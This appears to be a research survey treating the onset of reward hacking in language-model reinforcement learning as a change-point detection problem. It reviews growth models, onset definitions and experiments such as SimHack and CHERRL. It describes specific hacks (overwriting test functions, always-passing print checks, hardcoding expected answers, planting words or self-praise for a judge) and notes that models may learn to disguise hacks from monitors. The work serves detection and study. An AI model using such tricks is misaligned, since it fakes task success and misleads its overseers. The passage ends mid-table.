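# Detecting the onset of reward hacking during reinforcement learning as a change-point problem

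## Reward hacking in a training run and the change-point question

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. AI developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at programming, mathematics and open-ended writing. Hacking is often rare or absent when a training run begins, but it can spread until most attempts are hacks. Engineers who notice early enough can stop the run or resume it from an older saved copy of the model, but stopping a healthy run wastes expensive computation.

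Statisticians have worked since the 1920s on a problem with the same structure, usually called change-point detection or quickest change detection. The process behind a stream of measurements changes at some unknown time, and an observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

Detection matters partly because developers cannot close every loophole in advance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) argues that closing them all becomes harder as training environments grow more complex, and that building a hack monitor into the reward can teach a model to disguise its hacks.

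### One step of training

When a language model is trained to program with reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. At each step, the training software draws a batch of programming exercises as prompts, and the policy writes a group of responses, called rollouts, to each one. A group might contain sixteen rollouts. A grader runs each program against a set of tests and gives it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, so the next step begins with a slightly different policy.

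A common recipe for the adjustment is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others in its group. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the grader calls a function named run_tests in the same environment where it runs the model's program. A program that defines its own run_tests can replace the real tests with an empty check, and the grader then records a pass. If fifteen honest attempts at a hard exercise fail and a sixteenth attempt overwrites the tests, the group's mean reward is 0.0625 and its standard deviation is about 0.24. The hack therefore has an advantage of about +3.9, and each honest failure has one of about −0.26.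 Because the hack receives the same reward as an earned pass, the update pushes the policy towards overwriting tests.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hack rate

The grader's score is the proxy reward, the quantity that training increases. The true reward measures the intended goal, which here is whether the program solves the exercise. An experimenter who planted the loophole can measure true reward by running each program against a second set of tests that the program cannot access. In a real run, developers usually have no such measure, or have one that is impractical to apply at every step.

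The hack rate at a given step is the share of that step's rollouts that are reward hacks. Deng and colleagues recorded it at each step in 325 runs on coding exercises, with two kinds of loophole and two model sizes. Their data contain more than 19.3 million rollouts from more than 75,000 steps, or roughly 250 rollouts a step. The classifier that labels hacks makes some mistakes, but with batches of that size the measured rate would be noisy even if every label were correct. If each of 256 rollouts had an independent 1% chance of being a hack, a step would contain between two and three hacks on average, and about one step in thirteen would contain none.

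The training software already computes the proxy reward, but this reward alone cannot reveal the onset of hacking because it also rises when training succeeds. If 40% of rollouts pass the tests at step 50 and 60% pass at step 100, the policy may have learned to solve more exercises. Alternatively, honest solutions may have fallen to 35% of rollouts while rollouts that overwrite the tests grew to 25%. The average proxy reward is the same in both cases, so no statistical method applied to that average alone can distinguish them, however long the record.

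The same ambiguity appears when the grader is itself a language model that scores essays or medical advice against a list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias here means whatever the judge favours for reasons unrelated to quality, such as certain words or self-praise in an answer. They define hacking as a rise in expected bias while expected true quality stays level or falls. A training log records only the sum of bias and quality. To separate the two, they built an environment called CHERRL, in which one judge gives a clean score and a second judge adds a bonus whenever it finds a planted feature. The clean score comes from a language model and is only a reference for quality,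 but it makes the gap between the clean score and the proxy reward, which includes the bonus, visible at every step. In the runs where hacking took hold, the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or declined.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates well with the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured this correlation over 30 rollouts from each policy they examined, and found hacking in cases where it was clearly positive. In one experiment, on an Atari game, both rewards improved at first, but further training on the proxy then reduced the true reward. Agreement between the two rewards early in a run is therefore weak evidence that they will agree later.

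The documentation of an open-source run monitor describes a detector, *reward drift*, that fires when the mean reward moves steadily in one direction for a set number of steps. It issues only a warning, never a critical alert, because steady drift may be hacking or "the model is just getting better at the task". Drift alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a useful detector also needs a measurement that behaves differently in each.

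### The detection problem

Suppose such a measurement exists, for instance the share of rollouts that a monitor (a classifier or another language model) flags at each step. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard problem for such a series. The observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown time, the change point, and another from then on. A detector reads the observations as they arrive and at some moment raises an alarm. An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. For a correct alarm, the detection delay is the time between the change point and the alarm.

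Their worked example shows the trade-off between late detection and false alarms. They simulate observations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then shift the mean to 0.1 at observation 500, a change far too small to see in a plot. A detector that accumulates evidence, with its alarm threshold set at 2, catches the change 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but the detector would already have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Another simulated series would give different figures, but for any given detector the threshold sets the balance between prompt detection and long stretches without false alarms.

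In a training run, the observations are one or more numbers recorded at each step, and the change point is the step at which hacking begins, as the engineers define it. At 256 rollouts per step, detecting hacking 60 steps late means about 15,000 more rollouts and 60 more updates, many of which may reinforce the hack. A false alarm leads to an investigation or an unnecessary halt.

Detecting the onset of reward hacking during training is hard because the detector works online, so its decision at step 200 can depend only on steps 1 to 200. Locating the change in the complete log of a finished run is a different and easier task, since the later data show how the policy ended up behaving. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent for this retrospective task. The agent compares responses from early and late in the run, guesses what the shortcut is, and then searches between the two for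 the step where the shortcut took hold. On six runs in which hacking had occurred, the best version missed the reference onset by 4 to 16 steps in five cases and by 82 in the sixth. This accuracy is useful for diagnosis, but it does not indicate how quickly an alarm would have sounded during training, because the agent had access to the late responses from the start. The results also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because all six runs contain hacking.

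Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to a few small runs and use it to forecast, before a new run begins, the step at which at least half of the rollouts will be hacks. The median error was 11.3%. Such a forecast can help a developer choose a safer training recipe, but it does not replace monitoring the run, because repeated runs of the same recipe reach that point at different steps.

### From control charts to misspecified rewards

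Online detection began in factories. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, on which an inspector plots each new measurement and investigates any that falls outside a fixed limit. The chart works well for large, sudden faults. It is poor at detecting small, persistent shifts because the inspector checks each measurement separately and no single one looks unusual.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to recover that lost information. The detector keeps a running total that tends to fall while the process is normal and rise after a change. The total never drops below zero, so a long normal period cannot offset later evidence of a change. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Page's argument was heuristic, but later theorists proved that, under idealised conditions, no other rule with the same rate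 of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

Researchers studying reward hacking came to this question much later and by a different route. Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulated settings (road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game) with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In five of the nine cases the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway, with average speed as the proxy and average journey time as the goal. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast and stranded the passengers in the stopped car. Pan and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions and concluded that extrapolating a smooth trend would not predict them.

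These jumps appeared as model size increased. Each point was a separately trained policy, so the finding shows that behaviour can differ sharply between a smaller and a larger model, but not how suddenly it changes from step to step within a single run. Pan and colleagues framed detection as noticing when true reward starts to drop, with few false positives, which is close to a change-point problem. However, their benchmark, POLYNOMALY, consists of 74 finished policies, which a detector must classify as acceptable or problematic by comparing them with one trusted policy. Their baseline detectors measured how much a policy's choice of actions differed from the trusted policy's. Scores ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, where guessing gives 50%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Because the benchmark doesn't follow policies over time, it can't measure detection delay.

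### How far the two fields have met

Researchers have since brought change detection to language models, mostly outside reinforcement learning. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies Page's CUSUM to the words of a single prompt to find where an attacker's text begins. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch look for rapid transitions during fine-tuning on harmful examples, where the data are fixed in advance and there is no reward to exploit.

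Research on reward hacking has produced many quantities to monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, covers several, including the policy's distance from its starting point, the effect of small perturbations on the score, and outliers in a model's internal representations. Using one of these as an alarm requires a threshold with a known error rate over a whole run, and there is less evidence on how to set one.

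*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to change-point detection. Its method flags a response as a probable hack when the response's internal representation lies improbably far from those of the model before reinforcement learning, and uses the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training. The cut-off of 0.01 controls errors for one response at a time. Even if the method's statistical assumptions held exactly, a batch of 256 harmless responses would contain two or three flags on average at every step, so the cut-off alone does not determine how often a healthy run would be halted. The paper judges early stopping by the quality of the resulting model, which is a sensible test of usefulness but does not measure detection delay at a stated rate of false alarms.

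Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list the time from onset to detection among their metrics. Their main results are for single episodes in games, simulated robots and similar environments, where 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks and they caught 81.7% of the hacks. These figures don't show how long a clean run would last before its first false alarm.

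As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a calibrated online change-point detector on the reinforcement learning of a language model. A calibrated detector's threshold comes with a stated false-alarm rate for runs without hacking. The nearest claim, on an anonymous, undated web page called *Reward Hacking Observatory*, is that its alarm sounds about 380 steps before quality collapses and is right 94% of the time. The page gives neither the detector's design nor its false-alarm rate on clean runs, and the alarm needs a separate honest judge at every step, which most real runs lack. A proper test now looks feasible. Deng and colleagues plan to release their 325 logged runs, which would supply many onsets to detect, and researchers could measure the false-alarm rate using runs on the same exercises with the loophole closed.

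## How reward hacking grows during a run

Reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly at every step, and many policies already hack occasionally before training begins. The hack rate could therefore climb smoothly from its starting value, with no step at which hacking begins. A change-point detector, however, assumes that something changes at a definite time.

### The simplest growth curve

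Let $h_t$ be the hack rate at step $t$. The odds of hacking are $h_t/(1-h_t)$, the number of hacks for every rollout that is not a hack. Suppose each update multiplies these odds by the same factor, $e^g$. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + g\,t.$$

Solving for $h_t$ gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-h_0}{h_0}\,e^{-gt}}.$$

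While hacks are rare, the hack rate grows by a nearly constant percentage per step. In absolute terms, it grows fastest at 50%, then levels off as fewer honest responses remain. From a starting rate of $h_0$, it reaches 50% after $\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1-h_0}{h_0}$ steps. With $g = 0.225$, the odds of a hack grow by a quarter at each step, so a rate that starts at 1% reaches 50% in about 20 steps, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 31.

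This curve has no change point because it follows the same rule at step 1 and at step 30. Hacking seems to take off only because the early values are too small to notice.

The curve assumes that one hack rate describes all prompts, that batches are large enough for chance not to matter, and that every update favours hacks equally strongly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, but it can hold for the natural policy gradient, which corrects each update for the policy's sensitivity to its parameters. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the update rule for a simple policy with a separate parameter for each action. Each update multiplies an action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q$ is the action's expected reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a hack always earns 1 and an honest attempt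 earns 1 with probability $c$, each update multiplies the odds of hacking by $e^{\eta(1-c)}$, so $g = \eta(1-c)$. Growth is steady only while the honest pass rate $c$ stays the same.

Simpler and more common algorithms amplify rare behaviour more slowly. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove that a small update changes the log-odds of earning reward by roughly the step size times the update's alignment with the direction that separates rewarded from unrewarded responses. If hacks are the only rewarded responses, the plain policy gradient is that direction multiplied by $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the hack rate, so the log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly at a hack rate of 1% than at 50%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which leaves a factor of $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, so growth at 1% is about five times slower.

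Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, solve the GRPO case exactly for a policy with two kinds of response. They studied correct answers, but the same algebra applies to a hack that alone earns the reward. The quantity

$$\frac{1-2h}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}$$

falls by a constant amount per step and reaches zero when the hack rate is 50%. For a rare hack, the time to 50% is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{h_0}$, so a hack 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long. On the S-curve, it would need only a fixed number of extra steps. A hack with a starting probability of exactly zero never grows.

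This solution averages out random variation, which matters when hacks are very rare. With sixteen rollouts per group and a hack rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no hack and so do not reinforce hacking.

### Planted keywords

The AI company Prime Intellect has published data that can test these curves. Its *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for the writing task and a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the bonus. Measuring the hack rate requires no judgement, because a response either contains the word or doesn't.

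To study rarity, the researchers asked for a story about an ancient forest and ran a separate experiment for each of six words. The first three columns below give their measurements. The last two, calculated from those measurements for illustration, give the average gain in log-odds per step, which would be constant if growth followed the S-curve, and the average fall per step in the quantity from Rad and colleagues.

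| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% | Log-odds gain per step | Fall per step, square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The S-curve fits "forgotten" and "midnight" well, with almost the same growth rate for both, but it fails for the three rarest words, whose log-odds grew at about half that rate or less. The square-root law fits better. The quantity it treats as constant varies by a factor of less than two across the five words, while the log-odds growth rate varies by a factor of more than three and a half. This evidence is only suggestive, because the table appears to rest on one run per word and the law assumes a simple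 pass or fail reward.

The starting shares are uncertain. All six match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, so the researchers may have seen "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. But sampling error can't reconcile the S-curve with the data. For "ocean" to grow at 0.225 per step and still need 44 steps, its true starting share would have to be about 0.005%, and seeing it three times in 640 stories would then be almost impossible.

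In further runs with the word "silver", Prime Intellect describes three phases, in which the word's frequency stays near zero, climbs to about 50% over roughly 20 steps, and then remains above 50%. The company calls the third phase liftoff. The variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within 0 to 2 steps of liftoff in every run with hacking. This timing is almost mathematically necessary, because a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate $h$ has variance $h(1-h)$, which is greatest at 50%, the same threshold that defines liftoff. At a hack rate of 5%, the variance is less than a fifth of its maximum, so the peak is a poor early warning.

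### Whether a rare hack takes off at all

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks are merely slow to grow. Its experiments support this down to a frequency of about one response in 640. At that frequency, 100 batches of 128 would contain about 20 examples even if training had no effect, so the rewarded behaviour was never absent. The open-ended story prompt also had no constraints that would have rewarded a competing behaviour.

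Other experiments have found failures to learn at similar starting frequencies. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation with a probability of about 3.5% learned it after a 40-step plateau, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The models also differed in size and family, so the quotation's initial rarity may not fully explain the different results.

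A more controlled study suggests that chance decides the borderline cases. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool usually works but occasionally stops working. They studied a rare behaviour, switching to the other tool after repeated failures. This is legitimate problem-solving, not hacking, but the training algorithm, a form of GRPO, reinforces any rewarded behaviour in the same way.

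Most of their 210 runs learned to switch on either none of the nine puzzle rules (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs), and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor of take-off was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch, calculated from the model before training. The chance of take-off was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer because the familiar tool kept earning reward. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the one-in-232 level.

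The figure of 35 applies only to that puzzle world and training recipe. If language models behave similarly, two runs with the same settings can differ in whether and when hacking takes off, and a long quiet period doesn't prove that a run is safe.

### Competition from honest solutions

Growth also depends on how often honest attempts earn reward. In the formula $g = \eta(1-c)$, hacks gain on honest attempts twice as fast when 20% of honest attempts pass as when 60% do. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on coding exercises where the models could overwrite the test function. The fewer correct rollouts they let contribute to each update, the sooner hacking began. On easier exercises, one of the models kept solving problems honestly and never went on to hack successfully.

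On harder exercises, attempted hacks fell before they rose, rather than following a single S-curve. In the first ten or so steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the model's own code failed the new checks. These attempts earned little reward, and the policy shifted towards honest solutions until about step 25. It then returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and hacking came to dominate. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models across five random seeds (repeated runs with different random choices).

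Hacking can grow quickly even when the task is easy. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the visible task was to follow writing rules, and a response earned a bonus on top of its visible score if it contained the word "silver". Hacking reached 50% in 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule and almost never could, in 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted and the model always satisfied it, and in 77 steps when the task was moderately hard and the visible score could still improve. Because of the bonus, an honest response with a perfect visible score still earned less than one that contained the word. By contrast, a program that overwrites its tests earns only the same pass as an honest solution, so hacking loses its advantage when nearly all honest attempts succeed.

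Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an equation for this competition. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks. In an idealised version of training without sampling noise,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\,(L + qB).$$

The term $B$ measures how much hacks and correct answers differ in their effect on the model's parameters, and it is never negative. As hacks make up more of the accepted rollouts, $qB$ grows, so more hacking can lead to still more. The term $L$, called leakage, is positive if learning to give correct rather than rejected answers also favours hacks over correct answers. A sufficiently negative $L$ reduces the share of hacks.

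In their simulation, the starting mixture affected the outcome as well as the timing. Correctness improved when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace a string of digits, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. The grader eventually accepted 99.4% of responses, although only 2.2% of all responses were correct.

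In some runs, reward hacking does not take off. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the supposed hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed weak tests.

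### Forecasting the curve with SimHack

The simulator from Deng and colleagues, called SimHack, replaces the constant growth rate with one that depends on what the policy produces. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes, which differ in such things as model size, prompt order, rollouts per prompt and learning rate. For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It starts from the log-odds of correct responses and of hacks, each relative to the "anything else" category, and training adds an offset $\Delta$ to each. Apart from a smoothing term, the update is

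$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. The term $A_t$ amplifies or damps changes that training has already made, and $b_t$ adds a new push. The simulator calculates both from the simulated batch, weighting each correct or hacking rollout by its advantage. Coefficients fitted to real runs determine how strongly a success on one prompt affects every other prompt. If $A_t$ were zero and $b_t$ constant, the log-odds would rise in a straight line, so the S-curve is a special case.

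Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the onset of hacking for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. They defined onset as a hack rate of 50%, which is one of several possible definitions. Their 11.3% error is the average gap between the forecast and observed median onset across the eight recipes. The rank correlation between forecast and observed medians was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ranked the recipes in exactly the right order.

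The comparison method shows how much repeated runs of the same recipe differ. Each recipe had ten real runs, and the researchers used the median of five to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, and the rank correlation was 0.67. The error was 44.5% for a recipe that left the most hack-prone prompts until last.

When ten runs are split in half, the medians of the two halves always lie on opposite sides of the overall median, so even a perfect forecast of the overall median would have an error of about half of 23.5%. The simulator's 11.3% is therefore about as low as this test allows. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for a recipe with a low learning rate, probably because none of its runs reached 50% and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset instead. Without that recipe, the averages would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

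Prompt order had a large effect on when hacking began. Putting easy prompts first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because this grouped the hard prompts late in training, when few honest solutions competed with hacks. Four orders that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

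Onset also tended to come earlier with more rollouts per prompt. This seems to conflict with Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' finding that larger groups made take-off less likely, but they fixed the total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer groups. In the SimHack experiments, larger groups meant more rollouts at each step, so each group was more likely to contain a hack.

The initial hack rate alone does not determine how soon a policy reaches a 50% hack rate. Deng and colleagues found cases in which a policy that hacked more often before training took considerably longer to get there. One reason is that their count includes attempted hacks that earn no reward, which training doesn't reinforce. Another is that some hacks spread between prompts more readily than others. In one of their two environments, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and a program that passed only those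 tests still earned full reward. At first, most such programs were ordinary faulty solutions, and programs that listed the expected answers were much rarer. Listing the answers came to dominate because the same trick works on many exercises.

### Traces of cheating from earlier training

Earlier training can also prepare a policy to hack while leaving its initial hack rate close to zero. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test. It can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target, but the experimenters can still check exactly whether the answer solves the original problem.

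Before reinforcement learning, many developers train a model to imitate examples from a stronger one, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 15,600 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to. Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the examples, the models still began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero, but hacking emerged in most of them within 100 steps. In two models, the hack rate peaked at 80–90%.

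Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero in the model tested. A separate experiment kept the total at 2,000 examples and varied the share that were cheats between 5%, 10% and 20%. Hacking began earlier at 10% and 20% than at 5%, where it also rose most slowly.

However, susceptibility varied between models. Llama 3.1-8B barely hacked even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and one smaller model levelled off at a hack rate of about 19% when 5% of its examples were cheats. The S-curve always ends at 100%, so it cannot describe such a plateau.

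### What a ramp means for a detector

Most of this evidence points to a ramp that lasts tens of steps, sometimes after a quiet period or a false start. A detector designed for a sudden jump will respond late to a ramp. Suppose a monitor catches every hack but also flags 1% of honest rollouts, which is about two to three in a clean batch of 256. A hack rate of 0.1% adds about a quarter of a flag per step, too little to distinguish from the normal variation in false flags, while a rate of 10% adds about 25. The planted words suggest growth rates of 0.225 and 0.125. The climb from 0.1% to 10% takes about 21 steps at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one.

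Missing the beginning of a ramp does relatively little harm, because few rollouts are hacks at that stage. On an S-curve with $g = 0.225$, the policy would produce about 120 hacks before an alarm at a 10% hack rate and nearly 800 before an alarm at 50%.

How early a detector responds also depends on the size of change it is designed to find. A CUSUM designed for a jump in the flagged share from 1% to 50% tends to accumulate evidence only once the share exceeds about 15%. One designed for a rise from 1% to 5% starts at about 2.5%, which the same S-curve reaches about ten steps earlier, but it also reacts to smaller harmless changes in the share. Forecasts like SimHack's could help by indicating when to expect onset.

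Engineers cannot identify hacking from the shape of the curve alone, because legitimate learning can have the same shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to ordinary improvements in reward during training. Even when a monitor isolates the hacks, a change point may be hard to define. After a plateau or a retreat, the slope of the log-odds changes at some step. But if a hack grows steadily from the first update, as the planted words may have done, the only change point is the start of training, and engineers need another definition of onset.

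## Choosing the moment that counts as onset

To measure a detector's delay, researchers must first define which step is the onset. They usually choose the first step at which the hack rate reaches a threshold, but their thresholds range from 2% to 50%.

### One alarm under several thresholds

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, place the onset where hacks exceed 2% of the episodes in a step. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Deng and colleagues use the first step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

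On an S-curve, where the log-odds of hacking rise by $g$ per step, the number of steps between a hack rate of $a$ and a higher rate of $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{g}\left(\ln\frac{b}{1-b}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right).$$

The log-odds are −3.89 at a hack rate of 2%, −1.10 at 25% and 0 at 50%. With $g = 0.22$, roughly the value for the planted words "forgotten" and "midnight", the hack rate reaches 2% about 18 steps before it reaches 50%, and it reaches 25% five steps before.

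Suppose a detector raises an alarm when 10% of rollouts are hacks. The alarm is eight steps late under the 2% rule, five steps early under the 25% rule and ten steps early under the 50% rule. It would count as a false alarm under two of the three rules, although about 26 of the 256 rollouts in the batch were hacks. The gaps between the rules widen when hacking grows more slowly. At 0.12 per step, the rate for "ocean", the 2% and 50% marks are 32 steps apart.

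A low threshold catches the start of the ramp but is sensitive to chance. A batch of 256 exceeds 2% when it contains at least six hacks. If the true hack rate stayed at 1%, about one batch in 22 would contain that many, so the rule would soon flag an onset in a run where nothing was changing. Requiring two consecutive batches above the threshold makes this much rarer, at about one pair in 500.

A high threshold is robust to noise, but some runs never reach it. The run with the planted word "Tuesday" ended just short of 50%, so it has no onset under the 50% rule. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to such runs. This works for forecasting a median, but in a test of detectors it would treat a run that never hacked the same as one that crossed 50% at the final step. Prime Intellect also requires the word's frequency to stay above 50%. Checking this requires the rest of the log, so the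 rule can be used to score a finished run but not to raise an alarm during training.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a threshold that varies with how often the model answers correctly. They count a model as reward hacking at a given step if hacks outnumber correct answers, or if its share of correct answers has fallen below half of what it was before training. Let $c$ be the share of non-hacking rollouts that are correct. Hacks outnumber correct answers once the ratio of hacking to non-hacking rollouts exceeds $c$. That happens at a hack rate of 17% on their standard programming problems, where $c$ starts at about 20%, and at 33% on their easiest set, where $c$ starts at 49%.

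Part of the later onset on easier problems therefore comes from the definition. With $g = 0.22$, the definition accounts for only about four steps, but Wong and colleagues found that hacking began an average of 70 steps later on the easy set. Unless hacking grew far more slowly in their runs, most of that delay was real.

### Onset as a fall in true reward

A threshold on the hack rate doesn't measure performance on the intended task. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote programs for an incomplete set of tests with three known exploits, and a complete set of tests supplied the true reward. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. The hack rate didn't meet the 25% rule until around step 164. It was about 40% by step 180, so a 50% rule would put onset even later.

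In these runs, true reward starts to fall near step 100, but hacks become the majority only after step 180, so the onset depends on which of these points is chosen. Part of the gap comes from programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues don't count these programs as hacks, and they became more common before outright hacks took over. The hacks' share also grew much more slowly than that of the planted words, taking about 16 steps to go from 25% to 40%, compared with three on an S-curve with $g = 0.22$.

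*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) measures its alarms against a different event, a decline in quality that people notice. The paper dates this decline to the point where human raters prefer the model's output less than half the time. The alarms came a median of three checkpoints before that point, in runs sampled at ten checkpoints.

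Despite that lead time, the alarm may still have come after the hacking began. In one experiment on summaries, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm came at the fourth, when the correlation had already dropped by 0.15. The scores and ratings had been diverging for some time by then, so the alarm was late if onset means the start of that divergence.

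### How CHERRL dates an onset

Wang and colleagues avoid relying on a single threshold. In their CHERRL environment, the proxy reward is the clean judge's score plus a bonus for a planted feature:

$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean score} + \alpha b.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (general instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). In each run they planted one of four features: particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout.

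The researchers track two quantities at each step. The reward gap is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean score. Shortcut prevalence is the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature, which fixed text-matching rules detect. An answer counts as top-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99, and a step needs at least 20 such answers. They average both quantities over a five-step window centered on each step.

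A candidate onset is the first step at which both the gap and prevalence reach their thresholds. Combining three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) gives each run 12 candidates. Wang and colleagues take the most frequent candidate as the reference onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and report the earliest and latest candidates as an interval.

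The gap thresholds can be converted to hack rates. The two rewards differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. Gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 therefore correspond to 16% to 24% of answers, just under the 25% that Beigi and colleagues require. The clean judge's errors also cancel out of the gap. This matters because when two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, about as much as the thresholds.

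The construction leaves out the part of the researchers' own definition of hacking that requires true quality to stay level or fall, so a run can meet both thresholds while quality is still rising. On the HealthBench test, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The models that learned to use the planted words and the friendly closing finished at 44.4 and 43.2. Hacking removed most of the improvement they could have made, but neither finished below its starting score. A rule that required quality to fall below its initial level might never have detected an onset in those runs.

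### When hacking began in CHERRL

Hacking emerged in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly the planted feature was associated with good answers early in training.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Reference onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
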